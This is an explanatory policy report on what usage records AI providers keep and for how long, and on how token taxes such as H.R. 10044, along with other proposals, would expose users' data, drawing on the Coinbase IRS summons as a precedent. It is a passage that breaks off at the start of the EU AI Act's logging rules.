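# Privacy and power when governments regulate through AI providers' usage records

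## What AI providers record, how long they keep it, and why governments want it

Most people who use a large AI model do so through a provider, a company that runs the model on its own or rented computers and sends back the answers. The provider keeps some records of this use for billing, some so that users can return to old conversations, and some to catch people who use the service for fraud or hacking. Together these records are called usage telemetry, and they range from counts of how much text went in and came out to the full wording of conversations.

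Governments and legislators have started to want the same records for their own purposes. A tax authority could use them to charge for AI use by volume, a security agency could look for people who are planning attacks, and a regulator could check whether a provider has followed the law. These uses require very different amounts of information. A tax can be calculated from the amount of text alone, but finding someone who is planning an attack may require knowing what people wrote. Any such scheme also shifts power, because the state gains a view of what citizens ask in private and the provider gains an official role in watching its customers.

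### One medical question, layer by layer

Suppose someone tells a chatbot late on a Sunday night that their left hand has been numb for a week and that they take an antidepressant, and asks whether to see a doctor.

A provider's records begin with the user's account. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), which covers the ChatGPT chatbot, the company collects the user's name, contact details, date of birth, payment information and transaction history. It also collects the device's IP address, browser and rough location, and the time of each request. An official who saw only these records would learn that a named person pays for ChatGPT and was using it in a certain town at eleven on Sunday night, but not that the person had asked about a numb hand. Disclosing this much is harmless for most people, though not for someone whose employer or government forbids the service.

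The next record is the metering record, the billing entry for the request. Providers measure text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models while people are using them, covers four providers' documentation as of 22 May 2026. For each request, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports how many tokens came in, how many the model wrote, how many it used for reasoning before it answered, and how many it put into or fetched from a cache (a temporary store that saves the model from processing the same text twice). OpenAI, Google and Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for renting models from several companies, publish similar counts. Software developers see these counts when they pay by the token through an API, which lets one program call another. Subscribers who pay a flat monthly fee don't see them, but the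 provider's computers still have to process the tokens and can count them.

A question about a numb hand might be recorded as 60 tokens in, 500 of reasoning and 400 out. A question about repainting a fence could produce the same figures, so a single entry doesn't reveal the subject. But an analyst with a year of entries could work out when the person sleeps, when they began to rely on the chatbot, and which weeks they kept returning to one long conversation. Competitors with a year of a company's entries would have a fair idea of which months its laboratory was busy.

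The content log is the stored text of the question and the answer. Anyone who reads it learns about the person's hand, the antidepressant, the worry, and whatever else they mentioned. People also include their names, employers and home towns in their questions, and these details stay in the log even if the account number is removed.

Providers also run the traffic through automated classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories. A classifier attaches a safety flag to a conversation it classifies as breaking the rules. OpenAI may keep classifier outputs in its API's abuse-monitoring logs, next to prompts and responses. A question about a numb hand should not be flagged, but a follow-up about how many of the tablets would be dangerous might be. The flag itself contains only a category and perhaps a score, so it would look the same whether the user was a nurse, a novelist or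 a person in danger. Anthropic keeps a flagged conversation for up to two years and the classifier's score for up to seven, according to its *How long do you store my data?*. It may therefore hold the score for as much as five years without the text that could explain it.

The last kind of record is what the provider infers about the user. OpenAI estimates ages and collects the advertising interests of people on its Free and Go plans. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists chat summaries and "personalized insights" among the material its Gemini chatbot generates. If a provider stored a line such as "possible nerve complaint, takes antidepressants", an official would not need to read anything else. The line might also be wrong, and the user would have little reason to suspect it exists because they never typed it.

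### What agents add

The same person may then ask an AI agent, a model that can operate other software, to book the appointment. To do so, the agent reads mail from the clinic, opens a calendar and logs in to a patient website. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) reports a discussion at the Global Network Initiative, a group of companies, academics and civil-society organizations that works on privacy and free expression. Matt O'Shaughnessy, a technologist at the Center for Democracy & Technology, pointed out there that agents may have access to private messages, browsing history, screenshots and login credentials, and that users may not know how much an agent can access.

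Google's list of the data it collects for Gemini includes call and message logs, contacts and the content of the screen. When Gemini works in a remote browser, Google also collects captures of web pages and the cookies that hold the user's logins. When a ChatGPT conversation uses a connected app, OpenAI keeps the app's data as part of that conversation until the user deletes the conversation, even if they disconnect the app first. A provider's log now also holds emails from the clinic's receptionist, who never agreed to this collection.

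Agents also need a record of their work in progress, which works against early deletion. OpenAI does not offer its no-storage option on the part of its API dedicated to agents. Google stores the prompts and search results of its Deep Research agent for seven days, according to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. Customers can delete a session sooner, but they cannot turn the storage off.

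O'Shaughnessy added that a government can obtain only what the company has kept, and can link it to a person only if the company stored it in a form that allows this.

### How long the text stays

A retention period is the time a provider keeps a record before deleting it. Where no law fixes the period, the provider chooses it. Consumer services tend to keep conversations for a long time because users like to find them again. OpenAI keeps saved chats until the user deletes them, according to its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, and Anthropic does the same for Claude. Google's Gemini app deletes chats on a timer that the user can change. Amazon keeps transcripts from Alexa, its voice assistant, for a while even when users choose the "Don't save" option, according to its *Delete Alexa Voice Recordings and Transcripts Automatically*.

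Businesses that buy access through an API mostly get shorter default retention periods, because the provider stores their text chiefly to look for abuse. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* and, for Gemini, Google's *Abuse monitoring* give the general rules. Anthropic has separate terms for the Claude models it considers capable enough to need closer monitoring, and it lists those models in *Covered Models*. Google and AWS set their own rules for models that customers rent through their clouds.

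| Company and service | How long the text normally stays | Main exceptions | Version of |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; temporary chats, up to 30 days | Longer for security or legal reasons | 18 Nov 2026 |
| OpenAI, API | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs; some features store text until the customer deletes it | No text in these logs for approved customers, apart from images that may show child abuse | 6 Nov 2026 |
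| Anthropic, consumer Claude | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Up to 5 years, without identifying details, if the user allows training; flagged chats 2 years, safety scores 7 years | July 2026 |
| Anthropic, API | Up to 30 days | No storage by special agreement; flagged chats 2 years, safety scores 7 years | June 2026 |
| Anthropic, most capable models, business use | At least 30 days | Temporary no-storage option for eligible customers | 24 Nov 2026 |
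| Google, Gemini app | 18 months, unless the user picks another period | 72 hours with activity saving off; up to 3 years for chats that human reviewers have read | 5 May 2026 |
| Google, Gemini API | 55 days | Not stated | Feb 2026 |
| Google, cloud platform | Suspicious prompts only, up to 90 days | Up to 30 days for all text on other companies' advanced models; no storage for some approved projects | 23 Nov 2026 |
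| Amazon, Alexa with "Don't save" on | Until a transcript has been inactive for 30 days | Not stated | Undated |
| AWS, Bedrock | No durable storage if the customer selects the "none" mode | Bedrock blocks that mode for models that require retention | Undated |

Providers change these retention periods. In Ansari's snapshot from May, Google kept text from the designated advanced models for 60 days, twice as long as it does now. In 2025, Anthropic extended retention to five years for consumers who let it train on their chats.

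The no-storage option in the table is zero data retention, a contract setting under which the provider does not store prompts or answers after serving them. Providers offer it to business customers, usually on approval. It has never applied to personal ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. A hospital may therefore be able to ask about a patient's numb hand without the provider storing the text, while a patient who asks the same question on a personal plan has the conversation stored until they delete it.

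When a Google Cloud customer turns on zero retention for OpenAI's models, Google still records token counts, response times and billing data. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) advises corporate buyers to ask whether "zero" covers metadata, telemetry and safety signals as well as prompts. The setting would not prevent a government from taxing tokens, because it leaves the token counts in place.

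Zero retention makes safety monitoring difficult, and in 2026 providers and their customers fought over it. On 9 June Anthropic began to require 30 days of storage for its most capable models, including for business customers that previously had zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains why. Some attacks consist of hundreds of slight variations on one forbidden request, sent in the hope that one gets through, and an espionage campaign may look harmless in any single exchange. A system that deletes each request at once cannot detect either. The argument is good, and customers generally accepted it, but banks, hospitals and law firms had obligations of their own. Willing reports that Microsoft restricted the models internally.

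Under the compromise that followed, "zero" retention came to mean that the customer holds the text instead of the provider. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published in August, describes a system that keeps the text on computers the customer controls and lets automated software look for patterns across it. OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic announced a similar arrangement in September, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, which sends alerts to the customer's own staff. For one of its restricted models, Google stores logs inside the customer's cloud environment for up to 30 days and, where its contract rules out human review, also describes this as meeting zero-retention standards. Because the customer holds the copy in all three designs, an agency that wants the text would have to go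 to the customer, who would then know about the demand and could contest it.

Even the companies' own pages do not always make clear who holds the copy. In June, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers who used the model through Amazon had to share their prompts and answers with Anthropic for 30 days. By July, Anthropic was telling customers that the data stayed with Amazon's cloud business, AWS. In *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS also undertakes not to share retained text with the makers of the models. But Google's page of 23 November still requires users of Fable 5 on its cloud to share the data with Anthropic, although Anthropic describes that data as staying with Google.

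### Why regulators turn to providers

Existing AI rules mostly concern how a company trains a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Ansari finds that neither this threshold nor its American and British counterparts attach any duty to the use of the model afterwards. Ansari considers this a growing gap because developers can now get much more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer, taking many answers and keeping the best, or building it into an agent. Governing that use requires information about individual requests, which providers already have because they bill for them.

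There are also few providers, so a rule addressed to a handful of companies can reach a very large number of users without officials having to deal with each one. Heim and colleagues, whose work Ansari builds on, propose that companies selling computing power act as record-keepers and enforcers for the state. Banks already do something similar when they check their customers for money laundering.

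Ansari describes six monitoring mechanisms that could feed such rules. Four use technology that large providers already run: token counts for each request, separate counts for cached text and reasoning, a record of which region handled the request, and an authenticated account with a traceable log. The fifth would classify the type of work. Many large models activate only some of their internal parts, called experts, for each request, and a log of which ones were active could suggest whether the job was coding, recall of facts or heavy reasoning. No provider offers such a log to customers, and Ansari puts it two to three years away. Ansari rates the sixth, measuring energy and cost for each request, as speculative.

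These ratings concern whether the mechanisms exist, which is easier to show than whether an official could trust their output. Ansari's analysis of adversaries is much less encouraging. The mechanisms work only when users have low or medium skill and the provider cooperates, and none is adequate against a technically strong state that runs the models itself. The classification also has a weakness for privacy. Ansari puts stored prompts under account identity, alongside login systems and audit trails, instead of giving content logs their own heading, but a regulator might well need to know who a customer is without needing to read what they wrote.

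Governments want these records for three purposes: taxation, safety monitoring and compliance checks. Metering records suit taxation best, because a tax authority needs totals it can trust and a company to bill. Safety monitoring also uses flags and often the text itself, because it aims to find particular people or campaigns. Compliance checks examine the provider's conduct (whether it ran its filters, stored what the law required and kept data in the right country), so an inspector could often manage with system logs or a sample. Legislators do not always separate these purposes, and a record created for one is available for the others.

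There is a serious case for giving governments access to providers' usage records. Providers already score and act on these records under rules they wrote and can rewrite. A statute could add a judge's approval, a deadline for deletion and a right of appeal, none of which users can count on now. Anthropic also reports real misuse, such as fraud, cyberattacks and stolen business logins, some of it spread over many sessions and accounts, so no victim could see all of it. The main objection is that a duty to supply records can become a duty to keep them, so that a provider that would have deleted a conversation at once must store it in case an official asks for it.

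### Limits on use, and the questions to ask

Two principles of data protection law are relevant here, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation contains both. Data minimisation means collecting and keeping only what a stated purpose requires. Purpose limitation means using the data for that purpose and not for unrelated ones. Function creep occurs when purpose limitation fails and someone uses data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for.

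Abuse logs show how easily records kept for one purpose can be used for another. Google promises to use the text it logs from the Gemini API only to enforce its policies. That promise does not bind courts, and chat records already serve as evidence in criminal and civil cases, as TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* reported in August 2026. A tax register could also be repurposed, since the account totals used to calculate a bill would show investigators who uses AI unusually heavily.

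Participants in the Global Network Initiative discussion saw a trade-off between deleting data for privacy and keeping it for safety and better products. Anthropic's June rule is an example of this trade-off.

Six questions help to tell a modest scheme from an intrusive one, whether it is a tax, a reporting duty or a court order.

1. Which layer does the state need? If token totals would do the job, a demand for conversations has to find some other justification.
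2. Does the record carry a name? A total for each provider, a total for each customer and a log for each person could all come out of the same database, and they are very far apart in what they expose.
3. How long does anyone keep it? This includes the copy that the government makes, which the provider's deletion schedule does not touch.
4. Who can get it, and by what procedure? A warrant that a judge has approved for one account is a different thing from a standing feed to an agency, and a record that the tax office holds may be open to the police.
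5. Who checks the provider? The state sees what the company reports. Anthropic logs every occasion on which its staff open retained text, in a form the reviewers cannot alter, but the log belongs to Anthropic. Sealed hardware might eventually let outsiders verify some of these claims for themselves.
6. How can users escape it? They can move to a foreign provider, spread their requests over several accounts, or download an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can run without a provider. People with something to hide have the strongest reason to take that trouble, so a scheme that is easy to leave may end up recording mainly everyone else.

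## Taxing AI by the token

Taxation ought to be the easiest government use of these records to reconcile with privacy. A bill now before the US Congress tests this. Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced H.R. 10044, the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, on 6 August 2026 with two fellow Democrats, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs. According to the official record, U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), the bill would tax "artificial intelligence token usage" and create a Work Protection Administration within the Department of Labor. That agency would spend the money on jobs in areas such as child care, housing and health. The House has sent the bill to two committees and has not voted on it.

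The sponsors fear that AI will replace workers and so reduce the taxes that workers pay. About three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labor, according to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026). Taxing the profits of the leading AI companies would not make up for the lost revenue for now, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Lawmakers have therefore looked for something to tax that grows with the use of AI, whether or not anyone profits from it.

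### What H.R. 10044 would charge

The tax would fall on companies that develop, sell access to or modify large foundation models, which are general-purpose models that others build products on. According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary of the bill, each company would calculate two amounts every year and pay the larger:

- 2% of the fair market value of the tokens it processed
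- 3% of what it received for AI services, plus the value of certain dealings with related companies

A provider that processed tokens worth $1 billion and had revenue of $800 million would have a token amount of $20 million and a revenue amount of $24 million. It would owe the larger amount, $24 million.

At these rates, the token amount is larger only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue. A provider that sells everything at its list price never gets there, because its token value equals its revenue. If the provider above gave away more free use, so that its tokens were worth $1,300 million against the same revenue, it would owe 2% of $1,300 million, or $26 million. The token amount therefore matters mainly for free chatbots, deep discounts and subscribers who use far more than their monthly fee would buy. It might also cover a company's use of its own models.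 PRIA describes the base as tokens processed, which would include that use, but the announcement by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), describes it as tokens that companies sell.

Casar told *The New York Times*, in an interview excerpted on TaxProf Blog, that the double calculation was meant to stop companies from "rapidly changing the definition of a token". But a new definition would have little effect on a tax on value, because a company that made its tokens twice as large would count half as many and charge twice as much for each. A company would gain more by understating the value of its tokens, and fair market value is hard to determine for a model that a company uses only internally. The revenue amount limits how much a company can save this way.

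The tax rates stay the same while U-4 is at or below 5%, and both rise by formula above that. U-4 is an official unemployment rate that also counts people who have stopped looking for work because they think there is none for them. If the tax rates reached 4% and 6%, the provider in the first example would owe $48 million. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, points out that it would raise little money if the predictions of mass job loss are wrong.

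For the tax as described so far, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, would need only token totals for each model, a price for each kind of token, and the sales accounts. It would not need to know who the customers were. But every covered company would have to do the token calculation, even if the result never changed its tax bill.

The IRS can enforce an excise tax that has no audit clause of its own. The US tax code already requires anyone who owes a tax to keep the records the Treasury prescribes, and it lets the IRS examine books and summon documents and witnesses. Under H.R. 10044, the Treasury would write the detailed rules with the Departments of Commerce and Labor. Those rules, more than the bill, would determine whether a company reports one number a year or keeps a token ledger for each account in case of an audit.

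Two of the bill's provisions can't be enforced with token totals alone. The bill excludes some research and nonprofit uses, so somebody has to establish which uses those are. For open-weight models, the company that deploys the model pays the tax, but only if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs.

The tax plainly applies to an insurer that processes claims with an open-weight model on its own servers and dismisses 40 clerks. It is less clear whether the tax applies to a second insurer that uses the model the same way, dismisses nobody, and handles a third more claims without hiring. That insurer has avoided a cost, but it may not have reduced one in the legal sense. To decide either case, the IRS would need staffing records from before and after, and some account of what the model did. If the two insurers bought a commercial model from a provider instead, the question would not arise,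 because the provider pays the tax regardless of what its customers do with the tokens.

### A flat levy, and a tax collected by the cloud

The investor Mark Cuban has proposed a simpler, flat levy of under 50 cents per million tokens that would raise $10 billion a year. Raising that much at 50 cents would require taxing 20 quadrillion tokens a year, and a lower rate would require more. That volume is plausible, since Google said in October 2025 that it was processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, or more than 15 quadrillion a year, although that figure covered its services worldwide.

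A flat levy needs only one number from each provider, which makes it the least intrusive kind of token tax. But as token prices fall, a fixed charge becomes a larger share of the price. A charge of 50 cents per million tokens is a 5% tax when they sell for $10, a 50% tax at $1 and a 500% tax at 10 cents. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, puts the recent fall in token prices at roughly 200-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026) measures a related quantity, the cost of reaching a given benchmark score, and finds that it has been falling about 13-fold a year. Even at that slower rate, Congress would have to reset the levy every few months. A tax set as a percentage of value, as in H.R. 10044, adjusts automatically.

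The fullest design comes from three Oxford researchers, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper that urges technical researchers to make token taxes a priority. They would add a percentage tax to the provider's token bill. They would exempt smaller AI companies and tax only final consumption, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would go untaxed. The money would go to the country where the customer is, so that countries without AI companies or data centers would also collect something.

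Their collector is the cloud provider, the company that owns the computers on which the model runs. It would count the tokens, work out the tax and report the total to the government. If the AI company's own figures look doubtful, the cloud provider would go through three checks in order:

1. **Checks from outside the model.** The cloud provider compares the token count that the AI company reports with independent logs of what ran on its machines. It does not look inside the model.
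2. **Standard rates.** If the count cannot be confirmed, the AI company pays a fixed amount based on average use for that type of model. Norway does something similar with oil, which it taxes at an official price so that companies gain nothing by reporting a low one.
3. **Inspection inside the model.** The AI company has to show outside auditors how the model generates its text, so that they can confirm the number of tokens.

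Irwin and colleagues want the inspection to be a last resort, because it exposes trade secrets. But they concede that nobody has solved the technical problems of the two less intrusive checks, so a tax that began today would have to rely on the inspection.

An inspection reveals how the company's model works but need not touch customers' conversations. The outside check protects the company's secrets but gives the cloud provider new information about the traffic. Cloud companies already record how much computing a customer uses and whether it is training a model or running one. Irwin and colleagues would have them collect token-level data as well, "while preserving privacy", but leave the method to future research. Google, Amazon and Microsoft rent computers to AI companies that they also compete with, so each would gain an official reason to measure a rival's business. Where one company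 owns both the model and the computers, as Google does, the researchers would apply the same duties to the combined company, which would then be auditing itself.

### What each design has to record

The records a government needs for a token tax depend on who pays and for what, though most of the argument about these taxes concerns rates and economics. The table compares the designs, including one that needs no usage records, a bill from Representative Andrea Salinas that would charge data centers 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, reports Salinas's estimate that it would raise $1.76 billion a year.

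| Design choice | What the tax office must establish | Least revealing record that would do | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge on data centers' electricity (Salinas) | Electricity used | A meter reading for each site | Nothing about users |
| Flat charge per token (Cuban) | Tokens processed | One total for each provider | Nothing about users |
| Percentage of token value (H.R. 10044) | Tokens by model, and their price | A few totals for each provider | Business secrets |
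| Percentage of AI revenue (H.R. 10044) | Sales | Audited accounts | Business secrets |
| Exemption for small providers (Irwin and colleagues) | The provider's size | Audited accounts | Nothing about users |
| Tax by place of use (Irwin and colleagues) | Each customer's country | A total for each country, backed by billing addresses | Customers' location |
| Exemption for business customers (Irwin and colleagues) | Whether the customer is a business | A tax number for each business | Which companies buy AI, and how much |
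| Separate rates for languages (Irwin and colleagues) | The language of the text | A total for each language | The languages people use in private |
| Exemption for research or nonprofit use (H.R. 10044) | The customer's status, or the purpose of each use | A certificate for each organization | Projects, and possibly prompts |
| Charge on use that replaces workers (H.R. 10044, open-weight models) | What work the model did, and who did it before | Payroll and staffing records | Personnel files, internal messages, agents' logs |

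The amount the tax raises has little to do with how far down the table it falls. A flat levy could raise $10 billion and require only a dozen numbers, while an exemption for university research might cost the Treasury very little but require thousands of organizations to explain how they use AI.

### Whether fairness costs privacy

In the table, each exemption appears to make the tax fairer but reduce privacy. A tax on every token treats a charity's helpline like a call center that has just dismissed its staff. To treat them differently, the state has to find out which is which. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* likewise criticizes a token tax as inefficient because it falls on productive and wasteful use alike.

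The conclusion holds for some exemptions but not others. Exempting small providers doesn't reduce users' privacy, because eligibility depends on the provider's accounts. Taxing by place of use reduces privacy less than it seems to. Companies that sell digital services in the European Union already work out each customer's country for value-added tax, from evidence such as a billing address, an IP address or the country that issued the bank card. They report sales by country without naming the customers. The privacy loss comes from storage, since sellers that file through the EU's single online portal must keep the supporting records for ten years. The records don't include prompts, but they show who bought what and where the buyer was.

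Business exemptions also have a tested model that requires fairly little information. An EU company gives its supplier a tax number, and the supplier leaves the tax off the bill. American charities do much the same with exemption certificates for state sales tax. In both systems the customer proves its status once, and the seller doesn't ask how the customer uses the goods.

A token tax is worse for privacy when an exemption depends on what the AI is used for rather than on who the customer is. Suppose a university has one contract with an AI provider, under which a chemist analyzes data, a student writes a cover letter and the admissions office sorts applications. A certificate would be enough to prove an exemption for universities, but an exemption for research would require someone to separate the chemist's tokens from the rest. The university could ask its staff to tick a box when they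 use the AI for research, which takes little effort, but if an auditor doubted their answers, the obvious way to check would be to read what people typed.

The language rates of Irwin and colleagues have a milder version of this problem. A provider would have to run software over every conversation to identify its language, even if it reported only totals. Where officials distrust a minority, a yearly count of chatbot traffic in its language could do harm, and a count by region would be worse.

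Legislators could keep use-based exemptions but require those who want one to claim it, so that most people wouldn't have to disclose how they use AI. American farmers who buy taxed gasoline for their tractors can claim the tax back on their own returns, and an AI tax could work the same way. The provider would pay tax on every token and report a total, and a laboratory that wanted its share back would file a claim with evidence it chose itself. Everyone else would disclose nothing. Many small charities would lose out because claiming the refund would be more trouble than it was worth, and the law would give a discount to those willing to open their records. That still seems better than having providers record the purpose of every customer's use so that a few can have an exemption.

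The case for a token tax rests largely on companies replacing employees with AI, but the exemption for business use could spare those companies. Under the Oxford design, their tokens could be exempt as intermediate consumption, while a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe would pay the tax. The economic reason for the exemption is sound. The Cato Institute (2026) objects to taxes on chips, power and data centers because the cost builds up as each company in a chain passes it on, and the same would happen with tokens that businesses buy. But a legislature that accepts this argument and still wants to tax the replacement of workers would have to test directly whether someone lost a job to a model, which requires the most intrusive records in the table.

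### Weak points in the token itself

The number of tokens in a text depends on the model. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, and each family of models has its own. The same sentence may come to 20 tokens in one and 25 in another, and a sentence in a language the tokenizer handles badly may take several times as many as its English translation. Under a flat levy, speakers of that language would pay several times the tax for the same conversation. Irwin and colleagues worry less about differences between tokenizers, because a tax would push companies to make theirs more efficient. They take the language problem seriously, so they want separate standard rates.

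Units other than tokens are no better. Senator Mark Kelly's rival bill, the Make AI Work for Americans Act, would fund a program to respond to AI's effects on the workforce (Roll Call, *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'*, 2026). The bill puts a price on "computational processing" and defines a unit of it as 10 kilobytes of binary data (Leahey, 2026). Ten kilobytes holds about four pages of plain text, while a 3-megabyte phone photograph would come to 300 units. If providers had to count files that way, asking a chatbot to identify a mushroom from a photograph could cost as much in tax as giving it several novels.

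Tokens are also a loose measure of what AI is worth. The main alternative is to tax computing operations. Irwin and colleagues argue against this with the example of a model that writes a website's code in 1,000 tokens. If engineers halve the computing needed, a tax on operations falls by half although the website is worth the same, while a tax on tokens does not change. But the example assumes that the number of tokens stays fixed. Models that reason before they answer may use many thousands of tokens on a task that an older model did in a few hundred, and a later version may use fewer. A token tax would therefore also rise and fall with engineering choices.

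Irwin and colleagues consider a provider that overcharges its users while understating its token count to the government. It can split the same text into tokens in more than one valid way, secretly serve a cheaper model than the one it sold, or hide the length of the reasoning that users never see. They propose the checks described above, along with research on watermarks and sealed hardware that might one day prove a total without revealing the usage behind it. If the company bills by the token, an ordinary auditor could also compare its tax return with its customers' bills, and a gap between them would be hard to explain. Checking a sample of bills requires the names of some customers but none of their prompts. It would not help with free users, who receive no bill.

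People who run models themselves are the hardest to tax. H.R. 10044 makes companies liable if they use open-weight models to cut workforce costs, but it cannot make that use visible to the government. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips, with monitoring built into the hardware. This would expose much of the untaxed use, but it would also turn a tax on a few large sellers into a system for watching privately owned computers. If revenue is the only goal, losing some of it seems better than building that system, though the loss becomes harder to tolerate as the tax rises and more companies switch to running their own models.

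Another way to avoid the tax is to use a foreign provider, which The AI Daily Brief warns American businesses would do. It reports the same complaint from Palmer Luckey, who founded the military technology company Anduril, that a token tax falls on American companies and makes foreign models more attractive. Taxing by place of use would solve this in principle, since a foreign provider would owe the same tax on its American customers. In practice, the provider would have to register and identify those customers, and a small provider in a country that does not cooperate with the IRS has little reason to do either.

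### Taxing revenue instead

A tax on AI revenue avoids most of this. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of models. The tax office would need a company's sales figures, which its accountants already check. Nobody would have to define a token, choose a tokenizer or count anything in a conversation.

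If an office subscription includes email, documents and an AI assistant for one price, only part of that price is AI revenue. One way to calculate that part is to measure how much customers use the assistant, but this would again require usage data. American accounting rules already require companies to divide the price of a bundle according to what each part would sell for alone, and a tax could use the same method.

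A revenue tax also misses AI use that earns no revenue, such as free chatbots, AI built into products that a company gives away, and a company's own use of its models. The token amount in H.R. 10044 is partly meant to cover such use. To tax it, the government needs only one more total from each provider, the number of tokens it served without payment. In its first year, a combined tax therefore would not have to expose users any more than a revenue tax would.

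A token tax requires an official definition of the token, certified meters and officials who know how to read them. Once those exist, a later Congress could easily add a higher rate for some kinds of use or require monthly reports instead of yearly ones. A revenue tax creates none of this. If the aim is only to raise money from companies that sell AI, a revenue tax can do that with records that already exist. The case for counting tokens is strongest where providers give away a large share of their service, or where legislators want the tax to follow use closely as jobs disappear. Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution, whom Leddy quotes, doubt that any special AI tax would do much for the budget. They would rather reform the taxation of capital in general, which would need no AI records.

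### The Coinbase summons

Luckey has also objected that a token levy would create federal tracking of AI use. That is an exaggeration if each provider reports only a yearly total, because the total identifies no individual. The worry has more force for what the IRS may demand to check the total, or to find people who should have paid and did not. There is a precedent for such demands in another industry where a few companies hold the records of millions of customers.

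The IRS treats cryptocurrencies as property, so people who sell them at a profit owe tax. In November 2016 the agency asked a federal court in California for permission to serve a "John Doe" summons on Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange. This is a demand for records about people whose names the agency does not know. The IRS must show that the summons concerns an identifiable group, that there is a reasonable basis for believing the group may have broken tax law, and that the information is not readily available elsewhere. The court hears only the government at this stage, and it approved the request.

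The summons covered every American who had dealt in cryptocurrency through Coinbase from 2013 to 2015. Besides transactions, it sought user profiles, identity checks, correspondence and records of anyone else who had access to the account. The IRS had no evidence against most of these people individually. It suspected underreporting because, in each of the three years, only 800 to 900 taxpayers had electronically filed returns reporting a gain or loss that probably involved bitcoin.

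Coinbase refused to comply, and the government went back to court. In July 2017 the IRS narrowed its demand to accounts with at least $20,000 of buying, selling, sending or receiving in a single year. It left out customers who had only bought and held, and those whose payments Coinbase had already reported to it. The new demand covered about 14,000 account holders and 8.9 million transactions.

In November 2017 Magistrate Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley enforced part of what remained of the summons. Coinbase had to hand over names, dates of birth, addresses, taxpayer numbers, account statements and transaction records, including the name of the other party to each transaction. She refused the IRS's request for identity documents, correspondence and agreements that gave others access to accounts. She reasoned that the IRS first had to find out whether a customer had a taxable gain, and could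 ask for more about particular people if their accounts raised questions. In February 2018 Coinbase told about 13,000 customers that it would send their data to the IRS.

James Harper, one of those affected, received an IRS letter in 2019 warning that he might not have reported his cryptocurrency properly. Harper said he had paid what he owed, and sued. In September 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against him. It relied on the third-party doctrine, the US rule that people generally lose constitutional protection for records they hand to a company, and also held that the records belonged to Coinbase, not to him. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025. Since 2019, Congress has required a John Doe summons to be narrowly tailored to the suspected failure to pay.

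Customers' privacy in this case depended largely on Coinbase's willingness to fight the summons. Its refusal to comply led first the agency and then the judge to narrow the demand. Harper, who had no part in those proceedings, learned only afterward that the summons had affected him, and he lost his challenge. A provider that had agreed to collect the government's tax would be in a weaker position to refuse such a demand, as would a cloud company acting as auditor.

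Tax law also gives the records some protection once the IRS has them. The agency must keep return information confidential, with exceptions that include some criminal investigations. In April 2025 it agreed to share taxpayers' addresses with the immigration authorities under one of those exceptions, and lawsuits followed. The confidentiality rule does not cover the provider's own copy, which other agencies and private litigants can seek separately.

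How closely a tax on AI would repeat the Coinbase case depends on who owes the tax. Coinbase's customers were the taxpayers, which gave the IRS a group of suspects. Under H.R. 10044 an ordinary chatbot user owes nothing, so the agency would have little ground for demanding a list of users. A company that runs an open-weight model to cut its payroll would owe tax, but no provider would report it. The IRS could ask a cloud company for every customer that had rented more than a certain number of AI chips. It could support the request as it did in 2016, by comparing the many heavy users with the few returns. If a judge followed the Coinbase ruling, the agency would get names, dates and amounts, and would have to ask again for anything more. The chip register that Irwin and colleagues suggest could give it much the same list without a judge's involvement.

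## Laws that require AI systems to keep logs

The token taxes would use records that providers already keep for billing. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to create new records so that someone can later work out what an AI system did to a person and why. Its logging rules cover only high-risk systems and do not apply yet.

The Act can treat a system as high-risk because of its use or the product it belongs to. Annex III lists the uses, which include biometrics, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement and migration. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on lifts and medical devices, and covers AI that keeps such products safe. A general chatbot is in neither group, so the Act doesn't require a log when someone asks it about a numb hand. The Act would require logs if a hospital used the same model to decide which emergency patients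 to treat first.

### Which events, and who keeps them

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life, but the Act does not define an event. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, describes the log by its purpose, which is to help people spot situations in which the system may become dangerous or has changed substantially, and monitor how it performs once it is in use.

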